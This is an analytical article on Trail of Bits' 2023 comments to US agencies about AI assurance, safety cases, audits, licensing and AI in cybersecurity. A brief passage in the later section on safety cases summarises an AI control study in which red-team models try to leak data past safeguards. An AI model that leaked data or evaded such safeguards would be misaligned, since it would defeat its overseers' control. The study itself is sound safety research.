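# Trail of Bits' responses to US government requests for comment on AI

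## The requests, the company and the ideas it brought from safety engineering

Trail of Bits is a software security company headquartered in New York. In 2023 it responded in writing to four US government bodies that had requested public comment on artificial intelligence (AI). Its main recommendation came from safety engineering, the discipline used for aircraft software, nuclear plant controls and medical devices. Developers in those fields must state what a system will do and under which conditions, gather evidence for that statement, and let an independent assessor examine it. The company wanted regulators to treat AI the same way wherever mistakes could do serious harm. It also advised on where AI helps and harms cybersecurity.

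### How the consultations worked

A request for comment (RFC) or request for information (RFI) is a set of questions that a federal agency publishes and anyone may answer in writing. Agencies issue them early, before they have settled on a policy or purchase. US law does not require agencies to respond to comments on these exploratory requests, but if an agency later proposes a binding regulation, it must respond to the significant comments it receives on that proposal.

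The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president and does not regulate AI, published its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* in the Federal Register in April 2023, with comments due by June 12. The request concerned assurance, which means using evidence and argument to give outsiders justified confidence that a system has the properties claimed for it. NTIA invited comments from people in policy, law, business, academia, technical work and advocacy. They could skip any question, and their comments went on the public record. NTIA committed only to relying on the comments, along with other public engagement, in drafting a report.

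The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the Pentagon. Its *Ethical, Legal, and Societal Implications (ELSI) of Emerging Technologies RFI* (2023) limited responses to four pages and offered no reimbursement. DARPA had no obligation to acknowledge receipt, but said the answers might guide a future workshop.

Many kinds of organizations replied to these requests. Robertson, Silbaugh, Van Loo and colleagues (2023), a group of legal, computer science and data science scholars, answered NTIA in *Comments from Researchers at Boston University and University of Chicago*. The Institute for Progress (2023), a think tank, wrote to DARPA about forecasting the dangers of new technology. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST, 2023) answered the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which was preparing a national AI strategy. Trail of Bits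 was one of many respondents, and its filings could have an effect only by persuading the officials who read them.

### The four AI filings

The company had commented on public policy before, including on the regulation of intrusion software in 2015. The entry for Trail of Bits' *AI Accountability, Regulation, and Audits* (2023) in the company's online library lists four filings on AI.

| Date | Agency | Subject of the request | Title of the filing in the library |
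|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | NTIA | Audits, assessments and certification of AI systems | AI Accountability, Regulation, and Audits |
| June 2023 | DARPA | Ethical, legal and societal effects of emerging technologies | A Comprehensive Risk Assessment Framework for AI Assurance in Ethical, Legal, and Societal Domains |
| July 2023 | OSTP | National priorities for AI | Understanding the National Security Implications of AI |
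| December 2023 | US Army | Tools that list the components of AI models | Automated Artificial Intelligence Bill of Materials for AI/ML Ops |

The DARPA filing very probably answered the notice described above, because its title combines the notice's subject with the first topic on DARPA's list, comprehensive risk frameworks. The Army wanted an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a list of the components used to build, train, validate and configure a model, with the origin of each (Trail of Bits, *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools*, 2024).

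### A security firm with an assurance business

Trail of Bits, founded in 2012, tests software, reviews source code and models threats for clients in technology, defense and finance. By March 2023 it had more than 100 employees and had worked on the security of the Linux kernel and Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. The company profile in Khlaaf's *Trail of Bits’s Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC* describes a clientele "ranging from Meta to DARPA". Its clients therefore included a large AI developer and one of the agencies it advised on AI.

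Trail of Bits also sells the kind of examination it recommended. In March 2023, three months before the first filing, the firm opened a practice to assess the risks of AI systems. The announcement, Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023), invited organizations to get in touch about projects. When Trail of Bits (2023) presented its NTIA filing in June, it cited its experience in "safety auditing of mission-critical software" as grounds for its advice. A rule requiring independent assessment would bring such firms business. A commentary in Fortune (2026) made the same point about the FRONTIER Act, a bill for independent oversight of AI laboratories, saying it would create a market for auditors, evaluators and cybersecurity researchers.

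That commercial interest is a reason to check the company's arguments, but it does not refute them. Regulators were asking for this type of safety evidence long before anyone sold AI assurance. Khlaaf also told NTIA that the full procedure would be too rigorous for AI outside mission-critical uses, which a firm that wanted only to enlarge its market would not have written.

Heidy Khlaaf, then the company's engineering director for machine learning assurance, wrote the NTIA filing and contributed to two others. Her doctorate at University College London was in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. She had led safety audits of systems ranging from drones to nuclear power plants under standards such as IEC 61508, for electronic safety systems, and DO-178C, for aviation software. According to the introduction to an interview on the AI Now Institute's website, she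 was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021. She led the safety evaluation there of Codex, a model that writes computer code.

Khlaaf later moved to the AI Now Institute, a policy research group that presses for regulation of AI companies. According to her biography there, she led cyber evaluations for the launch of the UK's AI Safety Institute while at Trail of Bits. In September 2026, by then AI Now's chief AI scientist, she argued in an op-ed that AI companies should face independent oversight and real penalties, as airlines and banks do. That month she also applied a test from the 2023 filings to predictions that AI will kill everyone: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." The test suits a developer's assertion about a product better than a warning, because safety engineers routinely plan for accidents that have never happened.

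Michael Brown, a principal security engineer, wrote the OSTP filing, *Trail of Bits’s Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, with Khlaaf. His biography in the filing says that he worked mainly for the Defense Department and led research programs, funded by DARPA and the Office of Naval Research, that produced AI-driven security tools. According to the speaker slides for Trail of Bits' *Buckle Up, Buttercup* (2025), he then led the team behind Buttercup, a system that finds and repairs software flaws without human help. Buttercup won second place and $3 million in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025 (Trail of Bits, 2025). Brown was still at the company in February 2026, when he described Buttercup's combination of language models and conventional analysis tools in OpenSSF's *Buttercup’s Hybrid Approach* (2026).

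### Claims, safety cases and operating conditions

Three concepts recur in the filings. The first is the verifiable claim, a statement about a system that has a stated scope and is precise enough to be proved false. Brown and Khlaaf add that evidence or argument must support the claim, and that its scope should be relevant to a regulatory, safety, ethical or technical application. For software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, a verifiable claim (with invented numbers) would be "On photographs of adults taken with this clinic's camera, the system misses fewer than 2 in 100 melanomas." A trial could refute this claim, which does not cover children or pictures from a phone. "The system is safe" is not verifiable, because no test result would clearly contradict it.

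NTIA was already familiar with the idea. Its request cited *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a 2020 paper by Miles Brundage, Khlaaf and many others on mechanisms for supporting verifiable claims.

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use. It starts from one top-level claim and works down to the evidence. For the skin cancer software, the argument would have to cover the training photographs, the program that runs the model, and what doctors do with the result. Khlaaf notes that the US Food and Drug Administration requires safety cases from makers of infusion pumps, which deliver fluids and drugs into a patient's body. The regulator sets the goals, the developer chooses how to show that the product meets them, and the regulator grants a license only if the argument satisfies it. This leaves room for new technology that has no settled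 tests, but the regulator needs enough expertise to find flaws in a well-written argument.

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from automated driving, where the US road safety agency used it in a framework for testing. A car that drives itself safely on a highway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so its ODD would specify the road type and the weather. A safety claim then applies only within the ODD, and the safety case has to support it only under those conditions.

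### Two stages of justifying software

Software poses a special problem for a safety case because engineers cannot measure how often it fails by running many copies until some break. Mechanical and electronic parts fail at random, through wear or radiation for example, and engineers can measure how often. Software instead fails because of flaws in its design, such as letting two processes change the same stored value at once, and only a design change removes them. Khlaaf (2023) calls such failures systematic in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

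Engineers therefore justify software in two stages, which both the NTIA and the OSTP filings describe. In the first, "production excellence", assessors judge the quality of the design and development process. The developer helps its case by showing that it applied recognized standards systematically. These standards call for more rigorous techniques as the required safety level rises. Engineers express that level as the probability that a safety function fails when it is needed. The second stage is independent assessment, a thorough examination of the device or its software by people who did not build it.

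Khlaaf acknowledges that machine learning weakens the first stage. Several techniques that give confidence in ordinary software, including formal verification and comprehensive testing, do not carry over to trained models, and she wrote in 2023 that equivalents were missing or unfinished. She explains that a model's design "determines only how it learns, but not what it will learn". A team can therefore follow every coding standard and still produce a model that behaves badly. She proposes extending the process to the data by recording where it came from and how people selected it. These records help an assessor decide where to look, but they do not establish how the model will behave, so assessing a model depends more on the second stage than assessing an autopilot does.

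### Khlaaf's March 2023 paper

Most of the theory behind the filings comes from *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments*. Khlaaf cites it in four footnotes of the NTIA filing, and she and Brown cite it twice in the OSTP filing. Much of the paper is about vocabulary, on the grounds that borrowed words such as "safety" can give the public false confidence.

She mainly criticizes the habit of equating safety with value alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human values and goals. She argues that alignment is, in engineering terms, a system requirement, meaning a description of what the stakeholders want. Safety concerns the harm that may follow even when the system does exactly what they want, and it needs a separate risk assessment however good the intentions. This warning is sound, but she also says that alignment should not count as a subset of safety at all, which is harder to defend.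 Her own definition of safety includes harm from failures in the attempt to meet the intent, and a model that pursues something its designers did not intend seems to be such a failure.

She also distinguishes security, which protects a system from hostile surroundings, from safety, which keeps the system from harming its surroundings. Methods for ranking software vulnerabilities are therefore a poor guide to the harm a model may do. AI developers use "red teaming" to mean probing a language model for harmful outputs, which she considers closer to stress testing. In cybersecurity, the term means a staged attack that tests whether an organization can detect and respond to it.

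The paper adapts the operational design domain (ODD) to AI. Road type and weather help define the ODD of a self-driving car but matter little for a chatbot, so Khlaaf proposes five categories that an organization can extend.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Application/Domain | The field of use | Health, law, finance, critical infrastructure |
| Users/Agents | People who use, build, supervise or are subject to the system | End users, data labelers, people whose data trained the model |
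| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise | Sensors, training data, model parameters, interfaces |
| Protected Characteristics | Groups that may suffer disproportionately | Age, disability, race, religion |
| Assets | What the organization must protect | Computing power, data, money |

Assessors first define the application and decide which stage to examine, such as the design or the finished product. They then go through the categories and their combinations, asking what could go wrong in each. They grade each hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). The two grades form a hazard risk index, which Khlaaf takes from MIL-STD-882E, the Defense Department's system safety standard. The assessors propose mitigations, grade the hazard again, and repeat until no undesirable risk remains.

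Her worked example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data underrepresents part of the population. The hazard appears when someone uses it on non-white skin, and the likely result is missed cancers. The entry lists health as the domain, the end user as the person involved, training data as the vector, race as the characteristic and data as the asset. The hazard's rating is 2B, meaning critical and probable. A test of average accuracy might never expose the problem. The categories are useful here because the assessor has to consider race and training data together.

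The "B", which rates likelihood, has a weaker basis. Khlaaf says estimating likelihood is outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem for AI, so half of the index rests on the assessor's judgment. She criticizes security scoring systems for producing subjective numbers, and the same criticism applies to her index until someone can measure how often a model fails in a given use.

Khlaaf argues that the overall risk of general-purpose models is intractable to evaluate because they have no operational design domain and too many uses. She draws a comparison with aircraft, where the Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular design against specific requirements and no standard procedure exists for approving "generic" vehicles. She proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use. This makes each assessment manageable, but someone still has to carry out all of them,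 and the company that trained the model may know little about what its customers build. Some dangers also don't depend on the intended use. If a model is good at breaking into computers, an attacker can exploit that skill whatever use the developer declared. Khlaaf's June 2023 filing partly addresses this problem by recommending that evaluators establish what a model can do before they assess its risks.

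## June 2023: the comment to NTIA on audits and accountability

NTIA's request contained 34 questions about holding AI developers to account, and Khlaaf's reply for Trail of Bits addressed twelve of them. Most of her answers depend on the premise that nobody can audit or regulate an AI system until someone has stated what it is for. She started with NTIA's use of the word "audit".

### Claims, benchmarks and independence

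NTIA had described an audit as an assessment of performance against accepted benchmarks. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that lets people compare systems by their scores. Trail of Bits objected that a benchmark may be too narrow or unrelated to what the developer has promised. It argued that auditors should instead test verifiable claims, so that someone is accountable for false ones. Benchmark scores can then be evidence for or against a claim.

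The company also objected that NTIA's definition left out independence. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), NTIA's response to the comments, confirms that the request had allowed for developers auditing their own systems. Khlaaf quoted the safety standard IEC 61508, which defines a functional safety audit as a "systematic and independent examination". She argued that the public can trust the result only if the examiner is independent.

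The quotation supports her on independence, but it describes a different kind of audit from the one she wanted. Under that clause, auditors examine whether procedures comply with the plan and suit the objectives, and whether staff carry them out effectively. According to a note, the audit may be part of a wider "functional safety assessment". Claims about how a system behaves are tested in that wider assessment. The difference matters for AI because a company with excellent procedures can still train a bad model.

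Khlaaf also did not say what makes an auditor independent. When NTIA asked how vendors and customers should work together on audits, and what would make audits credible, she cited only *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, a 2019 paper by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield. They propose that governments license private regulators, which then compete for developers' business. A developer would still choose its own regulator, so the government would have to watch the regulators closely.

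### An example: a hospital triage chatbot

In an invented example, a hospital wants a chatbot to question patients arriving at its emergency department and mark each one "urgent" or "can wait". The seller advertises that the underlying model scored 92% on a medical licensing exam. An auditor could test, for example, the claim that among adults who type their symptoms in English at this hospital's check-in desk, the chatbot marks fewer than 1 in 200 urgent patients "can wait".

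The operational design domain (ODD) would limit the chatbot to adults who can type in English, at that desk, while a triage nurse is on duty. Children, patients too ill to type and people asking from home fall outside it, so the hospital needs a way to notice them and send them straight to a nurse.

The main evidence would come from a trial in which experienced nurses assess the same patients without seeing the chatbot's answers. Even if the chatbot missed nobody, the trial would need about 600 urgent patients to show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1 in 200. A chatbot that missed exactly 1 in 200 would have a 5% chance of getting through 600 without a miss (0.995^600 ≈ 0.05). If 1 arrival in 20 is urgent, the hospital would have to include 12,000 arrivals. The auditor would also want separate results for older patients and for people with weak English, and a new trial whenever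 the supplier changes the model.

The exam score shows almost none of this. Exam questions state the relevant facts clearly, whereas a frightened patient may not mention chest pain unless the chatbot asks. The score is also an average, so a model could reach 92% and still get most of the questions about heart attacks wrong. An exam also cannot show whether nurses stop checking on patients the chatbot has marked as able to wait. A poor score would still be useful, because it would give the hospital a reason not to start the trial.

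NTIA had also asked whether assessments should cover governance and purpose as well as technical questions. Trail of Bits replied that the two kinds of assessment are compatible, because technical tests supply evidence for legal and social claims about whether a system is fit for use. In the hospital, the error rate is a technical measurement, but its effect on patients depends on how many nurses are on duty and what they do with the ratings.

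One weakness of testing claims is that the seller may write them. For example, the seller could promise only that the chatbot replies within two seconds, and an auditor could verify that without learning anything about safety. Khlaaf wanted claims to be relevant to a regulatory, safety, ethical or technical concern, but someone has to enforce this. The regulator does so by setting the goals where the law requires a safety case, but nobody has that job in an unregulated field.

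### Capabilities before risks

A risk assessor normally starts by listing what could go wrong, which requires knowing what a system does and how it fails. Engineers know this about a pump or a valve, but Trail of Bits wrote that the capabilities and failure modes of large language models "are not yet fully understood". General-purpose models also lack stated operating conditions, a difficulty Khlaaf had raised in March.

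She therefore recommended that evaluators reverse the usual order and measure what the model can do, with benchmarks built for the intended application, before assessing the risks. For the triage chatbot, they would test whether it recognizes a stroke from a layperson's description and whether its answer changes when a patient rewords the same symptom. Only then could they write a sensible list of hazards and compare each with the level of risk society tolerates.

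The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose staff tested models for dangerous abilities, told NTIA that testing a model only under the terms of its intended deployment was insufficient. In its comment, which Goodman quotes, ARC asked for evaluators to have as much access as someone who had stolen the model. ARC was right about misuse, because a criminal has no reason to stay inside the operational design domain (ODD). Khlaaf's method is suited to assessing the risk of accidents in a known setting. An evaluator could use both approaches by first testing the model broadly for dangerous abilities and then assessing the risks of each use.

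### ALARP and the missing thresholds

NTIA asked whether accountability rules might hold back innovation or American competitiveness. Khlaaf answered with a principle from safety engineering, "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Under ALARP, a developer must keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Anyone who calls a safeguard a hindrance would therefore have to show that its cost is that disproportionate.

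Some invented numbers show how this works. An AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 million harm, so the expected loss is $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $0.5 million a year and costs $2 million, four times what it saves. If "grossly" means more than 3 times, the developer may leave the safeguard out. If it means more than 10 times, the developer must install it. The answer also depends on the estimated chance of harm:

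| Yearly chance of harm | Expected yearly saving | Cost divided by saving | Required at a limit of 3 times? | Required at a limit of 10 times? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $0.15 million | 13.3 | No | No |
| 1% | $0.5 million | 4 | No | Yes |
| 3% | $1.5 million | 1.3 | Yes | Yes |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the safeguard in every row because it always costs more than it saves. ALARP is designed to favor safety, and the size of the limit determines how much.

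Nobody could fill in such a table for AI in 2023. Trail of Bits complained that no law or regulation had defined risk thresholds for AI, and that developers had given no evidence of what accountability would cost them. It argued that legislatures and regulators should help set the thresholds, although businesses could set their own for low-harm applications. Until governments act, it said, the public is left with "implicit acceptance of thresholds as determined by those with self-interest" in building and selling AI.

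The complaint was fair, but both sides needed the missing figures, developers to show that safeguards cost too much and advocates to show how much harm the safeguards would prevent. Under ALARP, the developer loses when neither side can make its case. That is reasonable for a nuclear plant, where the law already puts the burden of proof on the operator. Whether developers of most AI should bear that burden was one of the questions NTIA was trying to answer.

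Khlaaf also suggested starting with basic practices for software safety and security. She wrote that existing AI systems did not follow even "rudimentary" ones, and that following them would cost no more than it does for other software. She gave IEC 61508 as an example. But later in the same filing, she listed that standard among those that support a safety case and called the whole process too rigorous for AI outside mission-critical uses. A developer of an ordinary chatbot could not tell from this advice whether to apply IEC 61508.

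According to Goodman, the US Chamber of Commerce's technology center told NTIA that an audit costs "hundreds of thousands of dollars", while a group working on certification called audit costs modest compared with the cost of development. Both may be right, since a price that is minor for a large laboratory could stop a small company from launching a product. An ALARP calculation would still need an estimate of the harm that an audit prevents.

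### The case against a general AI license

Khlaaf opposed a license for AI in general. She argued that developers build AI with the same methods as other software, and that it has no unique software components that would justify a separate scheme. She also argued that definitions of AI are so broad that a licensing rule would cover much ordinary software.

She wanted the rules for an AI system to depend mostly on the sector where people use it. Health regulators would deal with the triage chatbot and financial regulators with a bank's lending model. New rules would cover new kinds of harm, such as discrimination by facial recognition. Trail of Bits said in its summary of the filing that safety-critical applications would still need a license based on a safety case.

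The objection about breadth applies to a license for everything that counts as AI, but several organizations were asking NTIA for something much narrower. Goodman records that OpenAI supported licenses for future generations of "the most highly capable foundation models", meaning general models that other developers adapt to many uses. Microsoft wanted advance notice of large training runs and extensive testing before release. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, proposed certifying powerful systems before release, covering information security, safety culture and technical safety. A rule limited to the most capable models would exempt nearly all ordinary software.

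Khlaaf's argument about components is also a weak objection to these proposals. A language model may run on familiar hardware and code, but unlike ordinary software, its behavior comes from training, and she acknowledges in the filing that nobody fully understands what such models can do. This is a good reason to examine the most capable models before release, whatever their components, though it doesn't prove that licensing is the right response.

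Other commenters made a better objection to frontier licensing. Engine, a group that represents startups, warned of a "regulatory moat" around large companies that can afford to comply. OpenAI and Microsoft were among those companies. NTIA took the point seriously and concluded that governments must weigh requiring proof of safety before release against keeping the market easy to enter.

Regulation by sector has its own weakness in handling flaws that cross sectors. A health regulator can examine the triage chatbot, but banks, schools and law firms may use the same underlying model. If that model has a flaw that affects all of them, each regulator sees only part of the problem and may lack the staff to trace it to the source.

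### What NTIA did in March 2024

NTIA received more than 1,440 comments. About 1,250 came from individuals writing for themselves, and about 175 came from organizations or people writing for institutions. Nearly half of those 175 came from industry. An NTIA employee read every comment. The resulting report, whose principal author was Ellen Goodman, cites Trail of Bits in four footnotes, two on testing claims, one on independence, and one on licensing.

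| Subject | Trail of Bits' advice | NTIA's position |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of an audit | Test verifiable claims, with benchmarks as evidence | Test claims at a minimum, and apply other criteria whatever the developer claims |
| Independence | Essential | Use "audit" only for independent evaluations |
| Licensing | No general AI license, but licenses for safety-critical uses | Certifying all AI is impractical, but consider certification before release for some high-risk systems and models |
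| Who regulates | Mostly sector regulators | Sector regulators, with added federal capacity across sectors |

Trail of Bits probably had some influence on the passage about independence. Goodman writes that independence sustains public trust in the "accuracy and integrity" of results and is fundamental to auditing in other fields. The wording is close to Khlaaf's, and the footnote cites no other source. The company's influence on the discussion of claims is harder to judge, because the report also cites the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and others there. But NTIA dropped the phrase Khlaaf had criticized, and its new definition of an audit refers to "transparent criteria" instead of accepted benchmarks.

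NTIA agreed that testing claims has practical advantages. Auditors can often reach a yes-or-no finding, and consumer protection law already provides remedies for false claims. In 2015, for example, the Federal Trade Commission acted against sellers who claimed their phone apps could detect melanoma from photographs. But those remedies apply only when the seller has made a claim, so NTIA also backed evaluation by criteria independent of the developer's claims, such as accuracy or unlawful discrimination. The system whose seller promised only a two-second reply would then still be tested for missed emergencies. This fixes the main weakness in Khlaaf's proposal, provided that people can agree on the criteria.

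NTIA went further on audits than Trail of Bits had. It recommended that federal agencies use existing or new powers to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems and models as needed. It conceded that there might not yet be enough auditors and mature standards to cover every high-risk system at once, so some requirements might have to wait.

The report also addresses who counts as independent, a question Khlaaf had left open. Some commenters warned that developers who hire and pay auditors can "capture" them. Goodman points to the European Union's Digital Services Act, which takes into account services the auditor provided to the same company in the previous 12 months. A similar rule for AI could disqualify security firms from auditing recent clients, and it might affect Trail of Bits, which names Meta as a client.

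NTIA differed most clearly from the filing over regulation by sector. It found that some sector regulators lacked the expertise to oversee AI, and that foundation models carry risks across sectors. It wanted the federal government to be able to keep national registries of AI incidents and high-risk uses, and to review some systems or models before release. This would fill the gap in oversight beneath the triage chatbot. NTIA is an advisory agency, so its recommendations were not binding.

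### Safety cases and thresholds since then

Researchers have since tried to write safety cases for advanced general-purpose models. *A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak, Clymer, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) argues that a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company will not leak sensitive information. A red team builds models that try to leak data in a test environment. The developer must then justify three claims: that the red team brought out the model's full ability to leak data, that the safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

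The sketch covers one kind of deployment and one harm, which supports Khlaaf's view that a safety argument must specify where and how a system will be used. A safety argument for a model with thousands of uses would still take much more work.

The prediction about thresholds came true later in 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their own frameworks, each with levels of dangerous capability that the company itself had chosen. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of AI Now argue that AI laboratories and safety organizations have taken over decisions about acceptable risk that belong to democratic governments, and have used a supposed arms race to justify looser limits. They want military uses of foundation models to meet the thresholds that already apply to defense and safety-critical systems. This would be hard to carry out, because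 an engineer who cannot estimate how often a model fails cannot show that it meets a numerical limit.

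## July 2023: the response to the White House on AI and cybersecurity

OSTP, the White House science office, was drafting a National AI Strategy for the Biden administration. *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) contained 29 questions for the public, on subjects from civil rights and climate to jobs and public services. OSTP promised to consider all comments received by July 7. Brown and Khlaaf answered four questions for Trail of Bits: how to protect rights and safety (topic 1), how AI can help produce secure software (topic 5), how it can find flaws in critical infrastructure (topic 6), and what risks it poses to national security (topic 7).

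Brown and Khlaaf's answer to topic 1 mostly repeats Khlaaf's advice to NTIA on verifiable claims, safety cases and regulation by sector. The other three answers depend heavily on their judgment that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are useful for explaining code, dangerous for writing it, and "poorly suited" to finding or fixing security flaws.

### Language models as programmers

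Brown and Khlaaf based their warning about writing code on one figure, that GitHub Copilot, an assistant that completes code as a programmer types, produces vulnerable code about 40% of the time. The figure comes from *Asleep at the Keyboard?* by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021). They wrote 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce a known type of weakness, asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each, and obtained 1,689 usable programs. The researchers or an automatic scanner then checked each completed program only for the weakness that the unfinished program was designed to test.

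In one scenario, Copilot had to convert three randomly generated numbers to text. Its top-ranked answer set aside 32 characters for each number, which is too few for the largest ones, so the program could overwrite neighboring memory. In the main experiment, 477 of 1,084 programs (44%) contained the weakness being tested for. The rate was 50% for programs in C, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and 38% for Python programs.

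These are failure rates on tasks that the researchers chose because they are easy to get wrong. Brown and Khlaaf left out that condition, which makes the 40% sound like a rate for everyday programming. Pearce and colleagues also had no human programmers complete the same scenarios, so the study doesn't show whether Copilot was worse than people. Within these scenarios, though, their count was cautious, because they ignored every weakness except the one under test and treated unfinished code as safe.

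The surrounding code greatly affected security in one case. When Copilot had to write code to check whether a website user was a moderator, 11 of 22 programs had a password or similar secret written into them, but only 1 of 22 did when the unfinished program already loaded its database password safely. Pearce and colleagues suspected that Copilot had learned to follow good code with more good code.

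Brown and Khlaaf considered some uses of language models safer, such as summarizing code for new staff, predicting build errors and suggesting completions. The last use is hard to reconcile with their main evidence, because Copilot was suggesting completions in the study. More usefully, they advised that someone with security expertise check all of the model's output.

Later evidence supports that advice. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), a review, reports that newer versions of Copilot had improved but still produced insecure code. It also cites a study by Fu and colleagues of Copilot-generated code in GitHub projects, which is closer to everyday use, that found security issues in 24.5% of the JavaScript samples. Trail of Bits' *Evaluating Solidity support in AI coding assistants* (2024) describes the company's reviews of AI-assisted programs whose code handled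 familiar patterns well but the customer's actual case badly.

### The claim about guessing

Brown and Khlaaf made a stronger claim about finding flaws, arguing that a language model may seem to recognize a vulnerability because it has read articles about it. They wrote that its accuracy is "on par with or below random guessing" on programs that are neither public nor discussed online, but gave no source for this comparison. The only experiment they cited in support was Trail of Bits' own, which the company had described four months earlier in *Codex (and GPT-4) can't beat humans on smart contract audits* (2023).

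The company had spent those earlier months trying to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, in its audits of smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Staff reworded their questions until Codex did well on short examples, then gave it longer contracts. They asked, for instance, whether anyone could change a contract's owner, and whether a calculation could exceed the largest number the program can store (an integer overflow).

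| Question | Short examples | Longer contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Can the owner change? | Codex passed 6 of 7 tests | 15 reports from 8 programs, 4 of them false |
| Can a number overflow? | Codex found 10 of 11, with 1 false report | 12 reports from 5 contracts, 6 of them false |

Codex got good results on short examples, but slight changes to the code usually made the same question fail. Comments and variable names misled it, and it tended to answer yes. GPT-4 came out a few days before the company published, and staff tried it by hand. They found it better than its predecessor at analyzing contracts, but it still failed a test that the company sometimes gives job applicants.

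Trail of Bits reasonably concluded that the technology was not ready for audits. Auditors have to investigate every false report, and good conventional tools for smart contracts already existed. But the test can't support the claim about guessing. The company used public code that Codex had probably seen in training, and it did not measure how well guessing would have done. If 1 function in 20 has a flaw, random picks would be right 5% of the time, so a tool whose reports are right half the time would do ten times better than chance.

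The suspicion of memorization was better founded. When Wakabayashi, Wegener and colleagues tested GPT-4 for the smart contract security firm OpenZeppelin, they also found that it could spot flaws very similar to ones it had already seen but could not replace a human audit.

In March, the company had warned that its test fell short of scientific standards and that one or two more prompts might have succeeded. It expected models to improve quickly and thought the next generation might be capable assistants to auditors. Brown and Khlaaf left this forecast out of the July filing. The reason they gave OSTP, that language models are built for human languages, which are "inherently different from computer languages", would also apply to future models.

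### Reading a program as a graph

Brown and Khlaaf preferred AI that reads a program as a graph, a network of points joined by links. They cited *VulChecker* (Mirsky, Macon et al., 2023) without mentioning that Brown co-wrote it.

VulChecker addresses the problem that a programming mistake and the damage it causes may be hundreds of lines apart. A program might release a block of memory in one place and wrongly release it again much later, which an attacker may be able to exploit. VulChecker finds such flaws in four steps:

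1. It translates the source code into simple, machine-level instructions. Each instruction becomes a point in the graph, and the links record which instructions control others and where data flows.
2. It marks every place where damage could appear, such as each instruction that releases memory.
3. From each of these places it works backwards and cuts out the part of the graph that leads there.
4. A neural network passes information along the links, over hundreds of steps if necessary, and estimates whether the flaw is present. The programmer receives the exact line and the type of flaw.

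Training such a network takes thousands of examples with the faulty line marked, and few such examples exist for real software. So Mirsky and colleagues took artificial flaws from a public collection and inserted them into the graphs of real projects, varying the distance between cause and damage.

In tests for five kinds of memory flaw in 19 projects, VulChecker found 24 known vulnerabilities and one that nobody had reported. A commercial scanner found 4 of the known ones. An analyst who reviewed the top results from a version of VulChecker trained partly on real vulnerabilities found that 50% to 80% of the first 50 were correct.

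This is good evidence that a graph model can beat a conventional scanner on those five kinds of flaw. But it does not show that language models were the wrong tool, because the comparison was with scanners. Brown and Khlaaf also acknowledged that AI may be of limited use where training data is scarce, and wanted it to complement existing tools. Trail of Bits (2024) repeated that advice in March 2024, when DARPA gave the company $1 million to enter its AI Cyber Challenge.

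### Buttercup and the AI Cyber Challenge

The contest was a large-scale test of the judgment in the filing. Seven finalists built systems that searched for and repaired flaws in widely used open-source software, running for about 143 hours without human help. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 (86%) of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted and repaired 43. In the semifinals a year earlier, the systems had found 37%.

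Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, found 28 flaws and repaired 19. Trail of Bits spent about $40,000 running it, more than half on over 100,000 requests to language models. To find flaws, Buttercup relied mainly on fuzzing, a conventional technique that runs a program on huge numbers of inputs until something goes wrong. Language models suggested promising inputs and searched for flaws directly. They also wrote the repairs, with separate AI agents acting as software, security and quality engineers. For repairs, Trail of Bits preferred GPT-4.1, a mid-priced model, and gave it small, well-defined tasks.

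Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analyzed the contest data in *SoK* and found that repairs earned Buttercup 100.9 of its 219.4 points. Brown led Buttercup, so almost half of his own system's score came from work that he and Khlaaf had told OSTP did not suit language models. On OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Brown said he had once expected the contest to fail by relying too much on AI, and that the models repaired far more flaws than he had predicted.

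Memorization cannot explain these results, because the organizers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand to keep them out of the training data. Brown did note that the models had probably seen the open-source projects in training, which made repairs easier. The finalists found 22 flaws that ordinary fuzzing missed in laboratory runs of up to six hours, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mostly to language models. Some of these flaws appear only with specific input, such as a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form. Random changes to a file almost never produce such input, but a language model can work out the format from the code.

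The finalists also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. Not all were security problems. A follow-up by OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, found that some fell outside what a project's maintainers regard as a threat, and that an existing fuzzing service had already found one.

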